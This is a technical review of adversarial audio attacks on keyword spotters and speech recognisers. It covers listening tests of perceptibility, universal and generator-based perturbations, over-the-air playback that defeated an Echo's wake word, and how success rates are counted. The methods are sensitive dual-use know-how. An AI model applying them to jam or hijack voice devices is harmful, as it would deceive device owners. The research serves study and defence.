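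Schönherr and colleagues tested intelligibility with 22 listeners in a soundproofed room. Through headphones, each listener heard and transcribed nine original clips, nine adversarial examples and three clips containing only the perturbation. The listeners got 12.59 per cent of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61 per cent in the adversarial examples. Nobody made out the hidden sentence or recognised any speech in the perturbation-only clips.

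The same researchers asked 30 people to rate sound quality from 0 to 100 and excluded three of them for unreliable answers. Participants heard the original recording, adversarial examples made with thresholds at several tolerances, and one made without thresholds. They rated the version without thresholds significantly lower than those with them, so masking helped. But they generally rated the original highest, and the masked versions often came close to it for only one recording, which was of birdsong. In most cases, adversarial examples thus sounded different from the original even though the words remained completely intelligible.

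Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for three experiments and excluded three people who failed simple control questions. Each participant took part in one experiment and answered 20 questions. Qin and colleagues compared their masked examples with ones made for the same sentences by Carlini and Wagner's method.

| Question | Original | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
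| Share who heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Share who preferred the original to this version | – | 82% | 66% |
| Share who judged it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The perturbations in the masked examples were hard to notice but not completely inaudible. Participants who heard one clip on its own did not find the masked examples significantly noisier than the originals. In a direct comparison, people preferred the original 66 per cent of the time, more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

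Listeners' answers also depend on which other clips they hear. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiments with stronger perturbations, designed to survive echoes in a room. Listeners heard noise in only 6 per cent of the originals when these were presented alongside the much noisier clips, down from 19 per cent. The researchers suggest that people judge a clean clip differently once they have heard an obviously noisy one. A figure such as "23 per cent heard noise" therefore means little without the figure for unaltered clips from the same session.

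### Vadillo and Santana's experiment with spoken commands

Schönherr and Qin used sentences of read speech, which contain many loud sounds that can hide a perturbation. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested single words from Speech Commands to find out whether the usual measures of perturbation size predict what people hear.

One group of researchers attacked a small convolutional keyword spotter with MFCC input and twelve possible labels. For each label, they built perturbations meant to work on any recording with that label, so a single perturbation had to work on every "yes". They chose this harder task because they had judged perturbations made for a single recording to be undoubtedly imperceptible. They limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to 0.1.

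Earlier studies had treated a perturbation as acceptably quiet if its relative peak level was below −32 dB. The mean level of the new perturbations was below −40 dB for every class except silence, where it was −29.52 dB. In each of the other classes, between 89 and 99 per cent of clips met the −32 dB limit.

Vadillo and Santana then measured each clip in two parts. They defined the vocal part as the continuous stretch that contains 95 per cent of the recording's energy, and counted the rest as background. They also replaced the peak with the average size of the samples:

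$$\mathrm{dB}_{\mathrm{mean}}(\delta) - \mathrm{dB}_{\mathrm{mean}}(x), \qquad \mathrm{dB}_{\mathrm{mean}}(x) = 20\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|\right).$$

In the vocal part, nearly all perturbations stayed well below −32 dB. In the background, the great majority exceeded −32 dB, and about half exceeded −20 dB. The sound samples page for *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* includes a clip that just meets the −32 dB limit by the usual peak-level measure but reaches −7 dB by the researchers' own measure. Another clip measures −35 dB by the usual measure and −8 dB by theirs.

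#### The listening test

Vadillo and Santana sorted the original recordings by average level into low (below 50 dB), medium (50 to 70 dB) and high (above 70 dB) groups. Each of the 18 participants (12 men and 6 women) heard clips from only one group, with six people per group.

Each participant first listened to 12 clips, some clean and some perturbed. They named the command in each clip and rated how natural the clip sounded from 1 to 5. A 1 meant clearly artificial noise, a 4 meant that any noise probably came from an ordinary source such as a poor microphone, and a 5 meant no noise. Each participant then did six ABX trials and stated how confident they were in their answers.

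People made only 13 mistakes in 216 answers when identifying the words, 9 on the 110 clean clips and 4 on the 106 perturbed ones. The two sets contained different mixtures of words, with "down" making up 22 of the clean answers and only 2 of the perturbed ones, so the lower error count does not mean that the perturbations made the words clearer.

Ratings of naturalness were much less favourable to the attack. Participants gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5 per cent of the clean clips, but only 33 per cent of the perturbed ones. In the low group, they gave a 1 or 2 to 86.9 per cent of the perturbed clips and 14.7 per cent of the clean ones. In the high group, however, perturbed clips received a 4 or 5 slightly more often than clean ones.

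The ABX results depended on the level of the original in the same way. Each row covers 36 trials.

| Level of the original recording | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85 to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78 to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38 to 72% |

Participants were highly confident in more than three quarters of their answers about low- and medium-level recordings, but reported low confidence in three quarters of their answers about high-level recordings.

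#### What the results say about the usual measures

Vadillo and Santana conclude that the conventional measures do not reliably predict what people perceive. Perturbations that met the accepted limit on average were obvious to nearly everyone when the recording was not loud. Their division of recordings into word and background suggests that this happens because the perturbation continues through the pauses, where a peak measure still compares it with the loudest moment of the word.

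The L2 limit of 0.1 has the same problem. If it applies to samples between −1 and 1, and the levels refer to 16-bit samples, as the figures suggest, the average level of a perturbation can be at most about 28 dB. That is at least 22 dB below a recording at 50 dB and at least 42 dB below one at 70 dB. A perturbation at the limit can therefore be plainly audible in one clip and barely audible in another.

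The evidence is stronger against the −32 dB limit than against relative levels in general. The same perturbation has a lower relative peak level in a louder recording, and people did hear less of it in louder recordings, as the measure predicts. Vadillo and Santana do not report how closely the measure matched listeners' answers for each clip, or the level of each clip they played. Because the quietest recordings are the most likely to have exceeded the limit, the result for the medium group is the most informative.

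The high group's result does not prove that the perturbations were inaudible either, because the confidence interval extends to 72 per cent, a rate at which listeners could clearly tell the clips apart. The interval also treats the 36 trials as independent, although they came from only six people. Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), the same two researchers under their full surnames, later published the study in a journal. That version had 36 participants, according to SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a news item from an online community for security research.

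No single measure has replaced the old ones. In an article by his employer, the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo said that different kinds of sound would probably need different measures.

### Hearing a sound and paying attention to it

Later work has made perturbations harder to hear, at least for some tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues used their lowered thresholds to attack programs that remove noise from speech, making them output gibberish. They then gave an ABX test to 15 audio and multimedia researchers, who are probably better at it than most people. The listeners identified 59 per cent of the clips correctly on average. Schwarzer and colleagues' statistical test did not distinguish this from guessing, although they acknowledge that a less cautious test might have. The clips were five seconds of continuous speech with added noise and reverberation, which hide perturbations better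 than one word in a quiet recording does.

People pay less attention to a sound when they are not taking a listening test. In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) exploit this difference to attack voice assistants. They hide commands in music, choosing passages dense enough to mask them and smoothing out sudden peaks that would draw attention. The perturbations may be audible, but a little over half of the participants could not tell the result from ordinary music. The method depends on the carrier sound. According to Xu and colleagues, even small perturbations are noticeable in soft piano music. An attacker has even less choice of where to hide a perturbation in a one-second recording of "yes" with silence on either side.

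## 2019–2026: one perturbation for many recordings, and playback in a room

Most of the attacks described so far start from a finished recording. The attacker has all 16,000 samples of a "yes" and computes a perturbation that fits them. When someone says "yes" to a smart speaker, the device has already received the word by the time a full recording exists. To interfere with live speech, an attacker has to prepare a sound in advance that works on words nobody has spoken yet, and play it from a loudspeaker in the room.

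### Building a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation meant to work on many different recordings. Write $v$ for the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ for its budget and $\hat y(x)$ for the word that the network picks for recording $x$. In an untargeted attack on $m$ recordings, the attacker tries to keep $\lVert v\rVert \le \varepsilon$ while making the fooling ratio as high as possible:

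$$\mathrm{FR}(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x_i+v) \neq \hat y(x_i)\}.$$

The fooling ratio is the share of recordings whose label changes when the attacker adds $v$. Attackers usually raise it with a greedy algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues devised for photographs in 2017. The algorithm goes through the recordings one at a time and skips any whose label $v$ already changes. For each of the others, it looks for the smallest extra change $r$ that would change the label, adds $r$ to $v$, and projects the sum back into the perturbation budget.

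For a small example, let the perturbation consist of only two numbers, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and take three recordings of "yes". The gap between the logit for "yes" and the next-highest logit depends on the perturbation as follows:

| Recording | Gap |
|---|---|
| A | $4 - 2v_1$ |
| B | $3 - v_1 - v_2$ |
| C | $1 - v_1 + v_2$ |

The smallest change that closes the gap in A is (2, 0). This leaves a gap of 1 in B, and the smallest further change that closes it is (0.5, 0.5), which makes the perturbation (2.5, 0.5). Its L2 norm is 2.55, so if the budget is 2.4, the projection shrinks it to (2.35, 0.47). B then has a gap of 0.18, and the network classifies it as "yes" again. The program skips C because its gap is already negative, and returns to B on the next pass. It repeats these passes until enough labels have changed or it reaches a limit on the number of passes.

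### Why some words are harder to change

Vadillo and Santana made the perturbations for their listening test with a version of this algorithm that uses DeepFool to find each smallest change. They made five perturbations for each of the twelve labels, using five passes over a different set of 1,000 training clips for each perturbation.

The table gives the fooling ratios on validation clips, which the algorithm had not used. The "best" perturbation is the one that did best on its training clips. The last column gives the average peak level relative to the recording.

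| Label | Best perturbation | Mean of five | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 83.77% | 79.40% | −42.56 dB |
| Go | 80.06% | 80.90% | −41.88 dB |
| On | 75.65% | 53.28% | −46.31 dB |
| Up | 75.45% | 74.73% | −40.24 dB |
| Yes | 74.36% | 66.40% | −40.58 dB |
| Off | 73.48% | 70.85% | −42.01 dB |
| Unknown | 73.06% | 73.51% | −41.35 dB |
| Down | 65.55% | 64.51% | −40.63 dB |
| Right | 63.82% | 56.47% | −43.30 dB |
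| Stop | 61.82% | 57.30% | −43.92 dB |
| Left | 49.73% | 40.59% | −48.10 dB |
| Silence | 19.46% | 19.61% | −29.52 dB |

The perturbations carried over well to new recordings. The largest drop from training to validation clips was about 9 percentage points, for "up". The label "unknown" covers many different words, yet one perturbation changed nearly three quarters of them.

Fooling ratios may differ between words partly because the amount of noise differs. The four words with the quietest perturbations relative to the recordings ("left", "on", "stop" and "right") also have the four lowest mean fooling ratios among the ten commands. When Vadillo and Santana amplified the perturbations, the fooling ratios rose. All labels had the same L2 limit, so some perturbations may be relatively quieter because the recordings are louder or because the search stopped before reaching the limit.

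The chance selection of training clips also affects the result. Of five perturbations for "on" that differed only in their training clips, the best reached 75.65 per cent and the other four averaged about 48 per cent.

"Silence" needs another explanation, since its perturbations were the loudest relative to the recordings and still had the least effect. Vadillo and Santana suggest that a little added noise hardly changes a clip that is already noise. This is conjecture, but it fits how the network is trained, since its examples of "silence" are clips of background noise. "No" and "go" may top the table because they share a vowel, so the perturbation only has to disturb a short consonant. This is also conjecture, but counting how many clips of "no" became "go" would test it.

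### The penalty method

The greedy algorithm stops working on a recording as soon as the label changes, so many recordings end up only just on the wrong side. A slight difference in a new recording can then restore the right answer. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, proposed a penalty method that optimises over a whole batch of recordings at once. For a target word $t$, each recording contributes

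$$20\log_{10}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^2} \;+\; c\,\max\left(\max_{j\neq t} z_j - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

to the objective that the program minimises. The first term is the level of the perturbation in decibels. The second is the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, except that it stops at $-\kappa$ instead of zero. With $\kappa = 10$ and the target "no", the program keeps pushing until the logit for "no" leads by 10. This extra lead gives the perturbation a reserve for recordings that it has never met.

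Abdoli and colleagues use a change of variables to keep every altered sample in the valid range. They scale samples to between 0 and 1, convert them with $x' = \operatorname{artanh}(2x-1)$, add the perturbation to $x'$ and convert the sum back, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. Adding 0.1 to $x'$ moves a sample from 0.5, the level of silence, to about 0.55, but moves a loud sample from 0.95 only to about 0.96.

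They tested both methods on the network that won a 2017 speech-command competition run with TensorFlow. The network has 32 possible labels and takes audio samples as input instead of a spectrogram. They built each perturbation from 3,000 clips and tested it on 158,537 others.

| Method | Goal | Success on test clips | Mean SNR | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | chosen word | 85.5% | 27.4 dB | −18.9 dB |
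| Penalty | chosen word | 85.0% | 26.7 dB | −24.6 dB |
| Greedy | any wrong word | 83.4% | 28.5 dB | −18.4 dB |
| Penalty | any wrong word | 87.5% | 26.7 dB | −21.5 dB |

On speech commands, the penalty method therefore has no clear advantage in success rate, though its perturbations have lower peaks. Its advantage was much larger on one network that classifies environmental sounds, where untargeted success rose from 41.2 per cent with the greedy algorithm to 87.6 per cent with the penalty method. On another environmental-sound network, perturbations that the penalty method built from a single clip changed the label of 69.8 per cent of test clips on average.

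Abdoli and colleagues consider peak levels between −15 and −45 dB tolerable. That is doubtful, because except in loud recordings, Vadillo and Santana's listeners usually heard perturbations even when the relative peaks were roughly 20 dB lower.

### A network that generates perturbations

An attacker can also train a second neural network to produce the perturbations. *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses Wave-U-Net, a network designed to separate audio sources. It compresses a recording through five stages, then expands it to its original length. At the narrowest point, the researchers insert a learned block of numbers for the target word, so one generator can serve all ten words.

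In each training step, the program picks a target word at random and runs a batch of recordings through the generator $G_t$. It clips the output to $\pm\tau$, adds it to the recordings and feeds the sum to the keyword spotter. It then adjusts the generator and the block for that word to reduce

$$-\ln p_t\big(x + G_t(x)\big) + \beta\,\lVert G_t(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The clipping limit $\tau$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 and then 0.03, because starting with a loose limit made training more stable. All the slow optimisation takes place before the attack, so producing a perturbation then takes only a single pass through the generator.

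The target was a small convolutional network that took MFCC input, recognised ten words and had a clean accuracy of 89.2 per cent. All the methods in the table limited the largest change to 0.03.

| Method | Targeted success | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 11.89% | 0.05 s |
| Projected gradient descent | 96.03% | 1.36 s |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.92% | 9.16 s |
| Generator | 97.77% | 0.05 s |

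The generator is as fast as the one-step method and as successful as the slow ones. But it needs the complete recording as input, so it cannot be used against a word that someone is just beginning to say.

Xie and colleagues therefore replaced the recording with a list of numbers $U$ of the same length. They kept the trained generator fixed and adjusted only $U$ to make the output $G_t(U)$ work on as many training recordings as possible. One list serves all target words, and the block for each word turns it into a different universal perturbation. On average, these perturbations made the network misclassify 90.03 per cent of clips and choose the target word for 89.90 per cent, so nearly all the errors were the ones the attacker wanted. Perturbations built on a different network had a fooling rate of 73.48 per cent.

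Xie and colleagues compare their 90.03 per cent with 52.78 per cent for Vadillo and Santana's algorithm. Some of that difference may be due to loudness. The generated perturbations had an average relative peak level of −30 dB, about four times the amplitude of the roughly −42 dB typical in the listening test.

Researchers have since built universal perturbations for larger systems. *DUAP* (2026) describes ones that attack speech recognition and speaker recognition at the same time.

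### What a room does to a perturbation

Vadillo and Santana, Abdoli and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all added their perturbations to audio files in a computer. In a room, the perturbation and the voice come from different places and mix in the air. If $s$ is the delay of the perturbation and $n$ the background noise, the microphone records approximately

$$y = h_x * x + h_v * \mathrm{shift}(v, s) + n.$$

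The function $h_x$ is the room impulse response for the voice, the recording that a single sharp click from the talker's position would produce. It contains the direct sound and all the echoes. The star stands for convolution, which adds up a delayed and weakened copy of the sound for each echo. The function $h_v$ is the response from the attacker's position and also includes the loudspeaker's effect on the sound. Both functions include the microphone's effect.

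The delay is the hardest to control. Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) calculate in *AudioFool* that sound takes 233 samples at 8,000 samples a second, or about 29 ms, to travel 10 metres. Much smaller differences matter, because a perturbation for one recording often works by strengthening a wave already in the speech, which requires the two waves to be in step. At 1,000 Hz, half a cycle lasts half a millisecond, and sound travels 17 centimetres in that time. If the loudspeaker is that much further away than planned, the perturbation weakens the wave it was meant to strengthen. The attacker also doesn't know when the person will speak.

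Echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. In a room with only one echo, which arrives 10 ms after the direct sound at half the amplitude, a 1,000 Hz component becomes 1.5 times as strong because its echo arrives in step, while a 1,050 Hz component is halved because its echo arrives half a cycle out of step. The echo also carries energy from one frame of the spectrogram into the next.

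Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, and background noise fills the quiet spectrogram cells where small changes would otherwise have the most effect. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which attacks speech recognisers, lists the same obstacles: reverberation, filtering by the equipment, ambient noise, and the need to align the perturbation with the speech. It avoids the need for alignment by playing a universal sound before the speech begins.

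### Averaging over shifts and rooms

An attacker who can't know the delay or the room can optimise for many of them at once:

$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s,\,h,\,n}\Big[\ell\big(h_x * x + h_v * \mathrm{shift}(v,s) + n,\; t\big)\Big].$$

The expectation is an average over recordings, delays, rooms and noises. In practice, the program draws a few dozen or a few hundred random combinations at each step, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to update the perturbation. Shifting and convolution are simple sums, so the program can easily compute gradients through them.

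Suppose that raising a certain sample would change the loss by −0.4 at one delay and by +0.4 at another. The average is zero, so the program leaves the sample unchanged. If the changes in loss were −0.2 and −0.3, the average would be −0.25, and the program would raise the sample. The parts of the perturbation that remain help under most conditions, but each is weaker than those that depend on exact timing, so the attacker usually has to make the whole sound louder.

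Researchers usually compute the impulse responses from a geometric model of sound reflecting off the walls of a box-shaped room. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes generating over 700 rooms from a template by moving the walls, loudspeaker and microphone, then summing the gradients from all the rooms at every step. The program applies the same filter before the room's impulse response to imitate the loudspeaker and after it to imitate the microphone.

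Optimising a perturbation for many simulated rooms seems to work better than fitting it to the room where it will be played. *Imperio* (2019), an attack on speech recognition tested in real rooms, succeeded more often when it was optimised for many simulated rooms than when it used the measured response of the actual room. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, however, responses from a single simulated room worked almost as well as responses from 32 or 128, so the researchers suspected that the relative position of loudspeaker and microphone matters more than the room. Real playback in the same experiments reproduced the pattern of the simulated results, but with substantially higher error rates.

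### Adversarial Music and Alexa

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, tried to stop an Amazon Echo from detecting its wake word, "Alexa", while music played. They did not have Amazon's detection model, so they trained their own based on the company's published descriptions and computed the attack on that model.

Their perturbation is an audible sequence of synthetic guitar notes. The Karplus-Strong algorithm makes each note from a short burst of random samples, which it repeats while averaging neighbouring values, so the sound fades like a plucked string's. At 16,000 samples a second, a burst of 36 samples gives a note of about 444 Hz. The attacker can compute how the detector's loss depends on each note's pitch and volume, and adjusts only these, keeping the durations fixed. The objective averages over simulated rooms and includes a masking penalty like Qin and colleagues'.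 As written, it applies the same room response to the voice and the music, although in the tests they came from different places.

Li and colleagues tested the music by playing it aloud in a home. Two people said "Alexa" at an average of 70 decibels while a laptop played the music no louder than that. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of wake words that the device detected) and precision (the share of its detections that were correct).

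| Detector | Test | F1 without attack | F1 with attack | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | mixed in a computer | 0.955 | 0.117 | 4,000 |
| Emulated | played aloud | 0.934 | 0.110 | 100 |
| Real Alexa | played aloud | 0.925 | 0.110 | 100 |

The real Alexa's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.10, so it detected about 10 of 100 wake words. The precision of 0.11 seems less reliable than the recall. With 10 correct detections, it would mean about 80 false ones, yet Li and colleagues write that false alarms were relatively uncommon.

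They also counted the Echo's responses at different distances and volumes. Each entry in the next table is the total for three speaker positions and three angles, with ten attempts at each combination. Without an effective attack, the Echo should respond to nearly all 90 attempts.

| Volume of the music | Music 1.4 m from the Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dB | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 14 of 90 |
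| 60 dB | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 17 of 90 |
| 50 dB | 15 of 90 | 22 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
| 40 dB | 33 of 90 | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

Ordinary masking by loud music does not explain the effect. At 70 dB and 2.3 metres, the Echo responded 89 times out of 90 during random notes arranged as music, 86 times during random single notes and 89 times during real guitar music, but only 14 times during the adversarial music.

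The Echo responded every time when the music started one second after the wake word, and never when it started one second before. At 70 dB, it responded in 3 of 90 attempts when the music and the voice came from the same direction, and in 11 when they came from opposite sides, perhaps because its seven microphones can separate sounds from different directions. Li and colleagues report that the attack lost its effect when they left out the simulated rooms, but they give no counts.

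These results are strong evidence that the 2019 Echo was vulnerable to this attack, but they come from only two people in one home, and Amazon may have replaced the detector since. The attack also only had to stop the device from responding. Making a device respond to a command that nobody gave is a different and probably harder task.

### A perturbation that tolerates delay by construction

Fakih and colleagues avoided averaging over delays. They restricted the search to sounds that change little when shifted in time. The attacker chooses only the strengths of a set of frequencies, sets all phases to zero, converts the result into a short piece of sound and repeats it:

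$$v = g(z), \qquad \min_z\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x) = \hat y(x+g(z))\}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert g(z)\rVert_2^2 \le \varepsilon .$$

A piece of 240 samples lasts 30 ms at 8,000 samples a second, so shifting the repeated sound by 30 ms leaves it unchanged. But the attacker can choose the strengths of only 121 frequencies. A longer piece has more frequencies to choose from but is less tolerant of delay. The researchers found $z$ with a greedy algorithm similar to Moosavi-Dezfooli's, using DeepFool and batches of recordings.

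They trained two networks on the 35 words of Speech Commands plus a noise class, with recordings reduced to 8,000 samples a second. AudioNet takes audio samples, and SpecCRNN takes MFCCs. Both were about 92 per cent accurate on unperturbed recordings. The table gives the fooling ratios of perturbations mixed digitally with the speech.

| Perturbation built on | Construction | Tested on AudioNet | Tested on SpecCRNN |
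|---|---|---|---|
| AudioNet | samples | 73% | 60% |
| AudioNet | frequencies | 95.7% | 51% |
| SpecCRNN | samples | 78% | 74% |
| SpecCRNN | frequencies | 95.4% | 53% |

Perturbations built from frequencies did better than those built from samples on AudioNet, but worse on SpecCRNN, which is much closer to a typical keyword spotter. Fakih and colleagues nevertheless conclude that building the attack from frequencies is more effective. One possible reason for the SpecCRNN result is that a steady sound adds nearly the same energy to every frame, whereas a freely chosen perturbation can treat the beginning and end of the recording differently. This is conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why restricting the attack to frequencies helped so much on AudioNet.

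In the test with real playback, a laptop in a fixed place stood in for a person speaking. It played the recordings at full volume while a tablet recorded them, once in a quiet residential suburb and once in a busy university common room. For half of the test set, a pair of wired speakers played a perturbation at the same time. The researchers had first retrained the networks on unperturbed recordings from the tablet until the networks regained their original accuracy, so later errors were not simply due to an unfamiliar microphone.

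On AudioNet, the frequency construction had an advantage of up to 12.7 percentage points in real playback and up to 20.2 on the computer, but only at SNRs between 4 and 15 dB. The perturbation has about 3 per cent of the power of the speech at 15 dB and 40 per cent at 4 dB. With quieter perturbations the two constructions were about equally effective, and with louder ones any noise would have masked the word. Fakih and colleagues describe their attack as a way to jam devices, and at these levels people nearby would very probably hear it.

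### Loudness at the source and at the microphone

A single SNR is ambiguous in a room because it depends on where the sound levels are measured. Suppose someone speaks 3 metres from a device while the attacker's loudspeaker stands half a metre from it. Measured 1 metre from each source, the voice is 60 dB and the perturbation 50 dB, an SNR of 10 dB. If we ignore echoes, the level falls by 6 dB with every doubling of the distance, so the voice reaches the microphone at about 50 dB and the perturbation at 56 dB, an SNR of about −6 dB.

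For this reason, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) propose a dual-form SNR in *Room for Error*. One part describes how well the attack stays hidden at its source, and the other describes how strongly it acts at the victim's microphone. They argue that earlier research left out the acoustics that determine both.

In *Adversarial Music*, moving the laptop from 1.4 to 2.3 metres from the Echo weakened the music at the device by about 4 dB, and moving the person speaking from 1.3 to 3.1 metres weakened the voice by nearly 8 dB, ignoring reflections in the room. The SNR at the Echo could therefore vary by 12 dB without any change in how loudly the people spoke or the laptop played. With the music at 70 dB and 2.3 metres, the Echo responded to 8 of 30 wake words spoken from the nearest position and 2 of 30 from the farthest, as expected if the response depends on the level at the microphone.

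Cullen and colleagues combined some real-world testing with a fast simulator and ran more than 8 million evaluations. Playing that many one-second clips aloud would take about three months nonstop, so nearly all of this evidence must come from simulation. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5 per cent in relative terms, which would turn a 20 per cent error rate into about 39 per cent. Both are speech recognisers, and the effect could be much larger or smaller on a keyword spotter with ten or twelve possible answers.

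## 2018–2026: how attack success is counted for keyword spotters

Even a good keyword spotter misclassifies some clips before anyone attacks it. The same attack on the same recordings can have a success rate of 76, 80 or 81 per cent, depending on whether researchers count those clips as failures, exclude them or count them as successes.

### Rates and denominators

Take $N$ clips. Write $y_i$ for the correct word in clip $i$, $x_i$ for the original recording, $x_i'$ for the altered one and $C$ for the word that the network picks. Let $M$ be the number of clips that the network classifies correctly before the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, counts untargeted success only among these $M$ inputs:

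$$U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } C(x_i')\neq y_i\}.$$

The fooling ratio, commonly used for universal perturbations, is the fraction of all $N$ clips whose predicted label changes after the attack, regardless of the correct word. For example, if the network labels a "yes" clip as "left" before the attack and "no" after it, the clip counts as a success even though both labels are wrong.

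Robust accuracy also divides by all $N$ clips. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}.$$

A perturbation of zero is within any budget, so a clip that the network already misclassifies counts as an error even if the attack corrects the prediction. No experiment can try every perturbation, so the accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper limit on $R$.

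Suppose a keyword spotter classifies 950 of 1,000 clips correctly. An attack flips 760 of these, and the other 50 clips stay wrong.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success on correctly classified clips | 760 / 950 | 80% |
| Total error under attack | (760 + 50) / 1,000 | 81% |
| Robust accuracy against this attack | (950 − 760) / 1,000 | 19% |
| Fooling ratio, if the 50 keep their wrong labels | 760 / 1,000 | 76% |

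Suppose a keyword spotter classifies 950 of 1,000 clips correctly, and an attack causes errors on 760 of those 950, a success rate of 80 per cent. The fooling ratio, the share of all clips whose predicted word changes, is then 76 per cent if the predictions for the 50 clips already misclassified stay the same. If all 50 change from one wrong word to another, it rises to 81 per cent. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy times the share of attacks on correctly classified clips that fail, here 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 per cent.

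Measuring attack success only on correctly classified clips can make an inaccurate network look robust. Suppose one network gets 950 of 1,000 clips right and an attack flips 760 of them, a success rate of 80 per cent. A second network gets only 600 right and the attack flips 420, a rate of 70 per cent. The attack succeeds less often on the second network, but leaves it with only 180 correct clips, compared with 190 for the first. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) points out this problem for image classifiers trained with random noise. As the classifiers' accuracy fell, the researchers had fewer images on which to test an attack.

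Other studies choose the clips even more narrowly. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses 1,000 Speech Commands clips, 100 for each of ten words, that the network classified correctly before the attacks and misclassified after them. This suits the paper's aim of recovering the original label. But every attack has a 100 per cent success rate on such a set, so the set cannot be used to measure how vulnerable the network was.

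### Targeted and transferred attacks

For a targeted attack, let $t_i$ be the wrong word that the attacker wants for clip $i$. Xie and colleagues divide by all attempts:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i')=t_i\}, \qquad t_i\neq y_i.$$

If the model classifies 570 of the 760 flipped clips in the example as the target word, and none of the 50 clips it misclassified before the attack, targeted success is 57 per cent of all 1,000 attempts, or 60 per cent of the 950 attempts on correctly classified clips.

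Targeted success and remaining accuracy need not add up to 100 per cent, because the classifier may hear some clips as a wrong word that the attacker did not choose. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) reports both figures for a spectrogram transformer with a clean accuracy of 98.37 per cent on Speech Commands. The paper's own attack passes the recording through a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into a short series of numbers, and alters those numbers before the codec turns them back into sound. In the table, the share of other wrong words is 100 per cent minus the two reported figures.

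| Targeted attack | Still correct | Chosen word | Another wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 93.46% | 3.63% | 2.91% |
| Projected gradient descent | 85.81% | 12.63% | 1.56% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 32.69% | 66.22% | 1.09% |
| Xie and colleagues' generator | 3.53% | 80.77% | 15.70% |
| Generative adversarial network | 6.42% | 93.56% | 0.02% |
| Codec attack | 3.32% | 77.65% | 19.03% |

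The codec attack leaves the fewest clips correctly classified, but the generative adversarial network produces the attacker's chosen word much more often. The codec attack would therefore be the better choice for making a smart lock ignore its owner, and the generative adversarial network for turning "close" into "open".

Transfer success measures how well perturbations built on one network, $A$, work on another, $B$. If it counts only clips that $B$ classifies correctly, it is

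$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{B(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } B(x_i')\neq y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{B(x_i)=y_i\}},$$

where the attacker computes $x_i'$ on $A$. Some researchers also leave out the clips on which the perturbation failed against $A$, which usually raises the result.

Deng and colleagues instead count every error that $B$ makes on 350 clips, so unaltered clips already have a "success rate" of 13.7 per cent on Wav2KWS and 0.3 per cent on the keyword transformer. A basic iterative attack built on BC-ResNet reached 43.0 per cent on Wav2KWS and 50.3 per cent on the transformer. If the clips that were already wrong stayed wrong, the attack made Wav2KWS misclassify 34 per cent of the clips it had classified correctly and the transformer 50 per cent, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 7.

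The same adjustment makes little difference when an attack almost always works. With Xie and colleagues' universal perturbations, the network misclassified 90.03 per cent of clips, and its accuracy on clean clips was 89.2 per cent. Excluding the clips it misclassified without the perturbations lowers the success rate to 88.8 per cent.

### Hard pairs, "unknown" and "silence"

A source-to-target table gives targeted success for each pair of words. The following numbers are invented, but their pattern resembles one Du and colleagues found, in which "yes" became "stop" far more quickly than "stop" became "yes".

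| Spoken word | to "yes" | to "no" | to "stop" | to "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | – | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| "no" | 70% | – | 96% | 99% |
| "stop" | 10% | 65% | – | 70% |
| "go" | 72% | 99% | 99% | – |

The average over the twelve pairs is 80 per cent, although single pairs range from 10 to 99 per cent.

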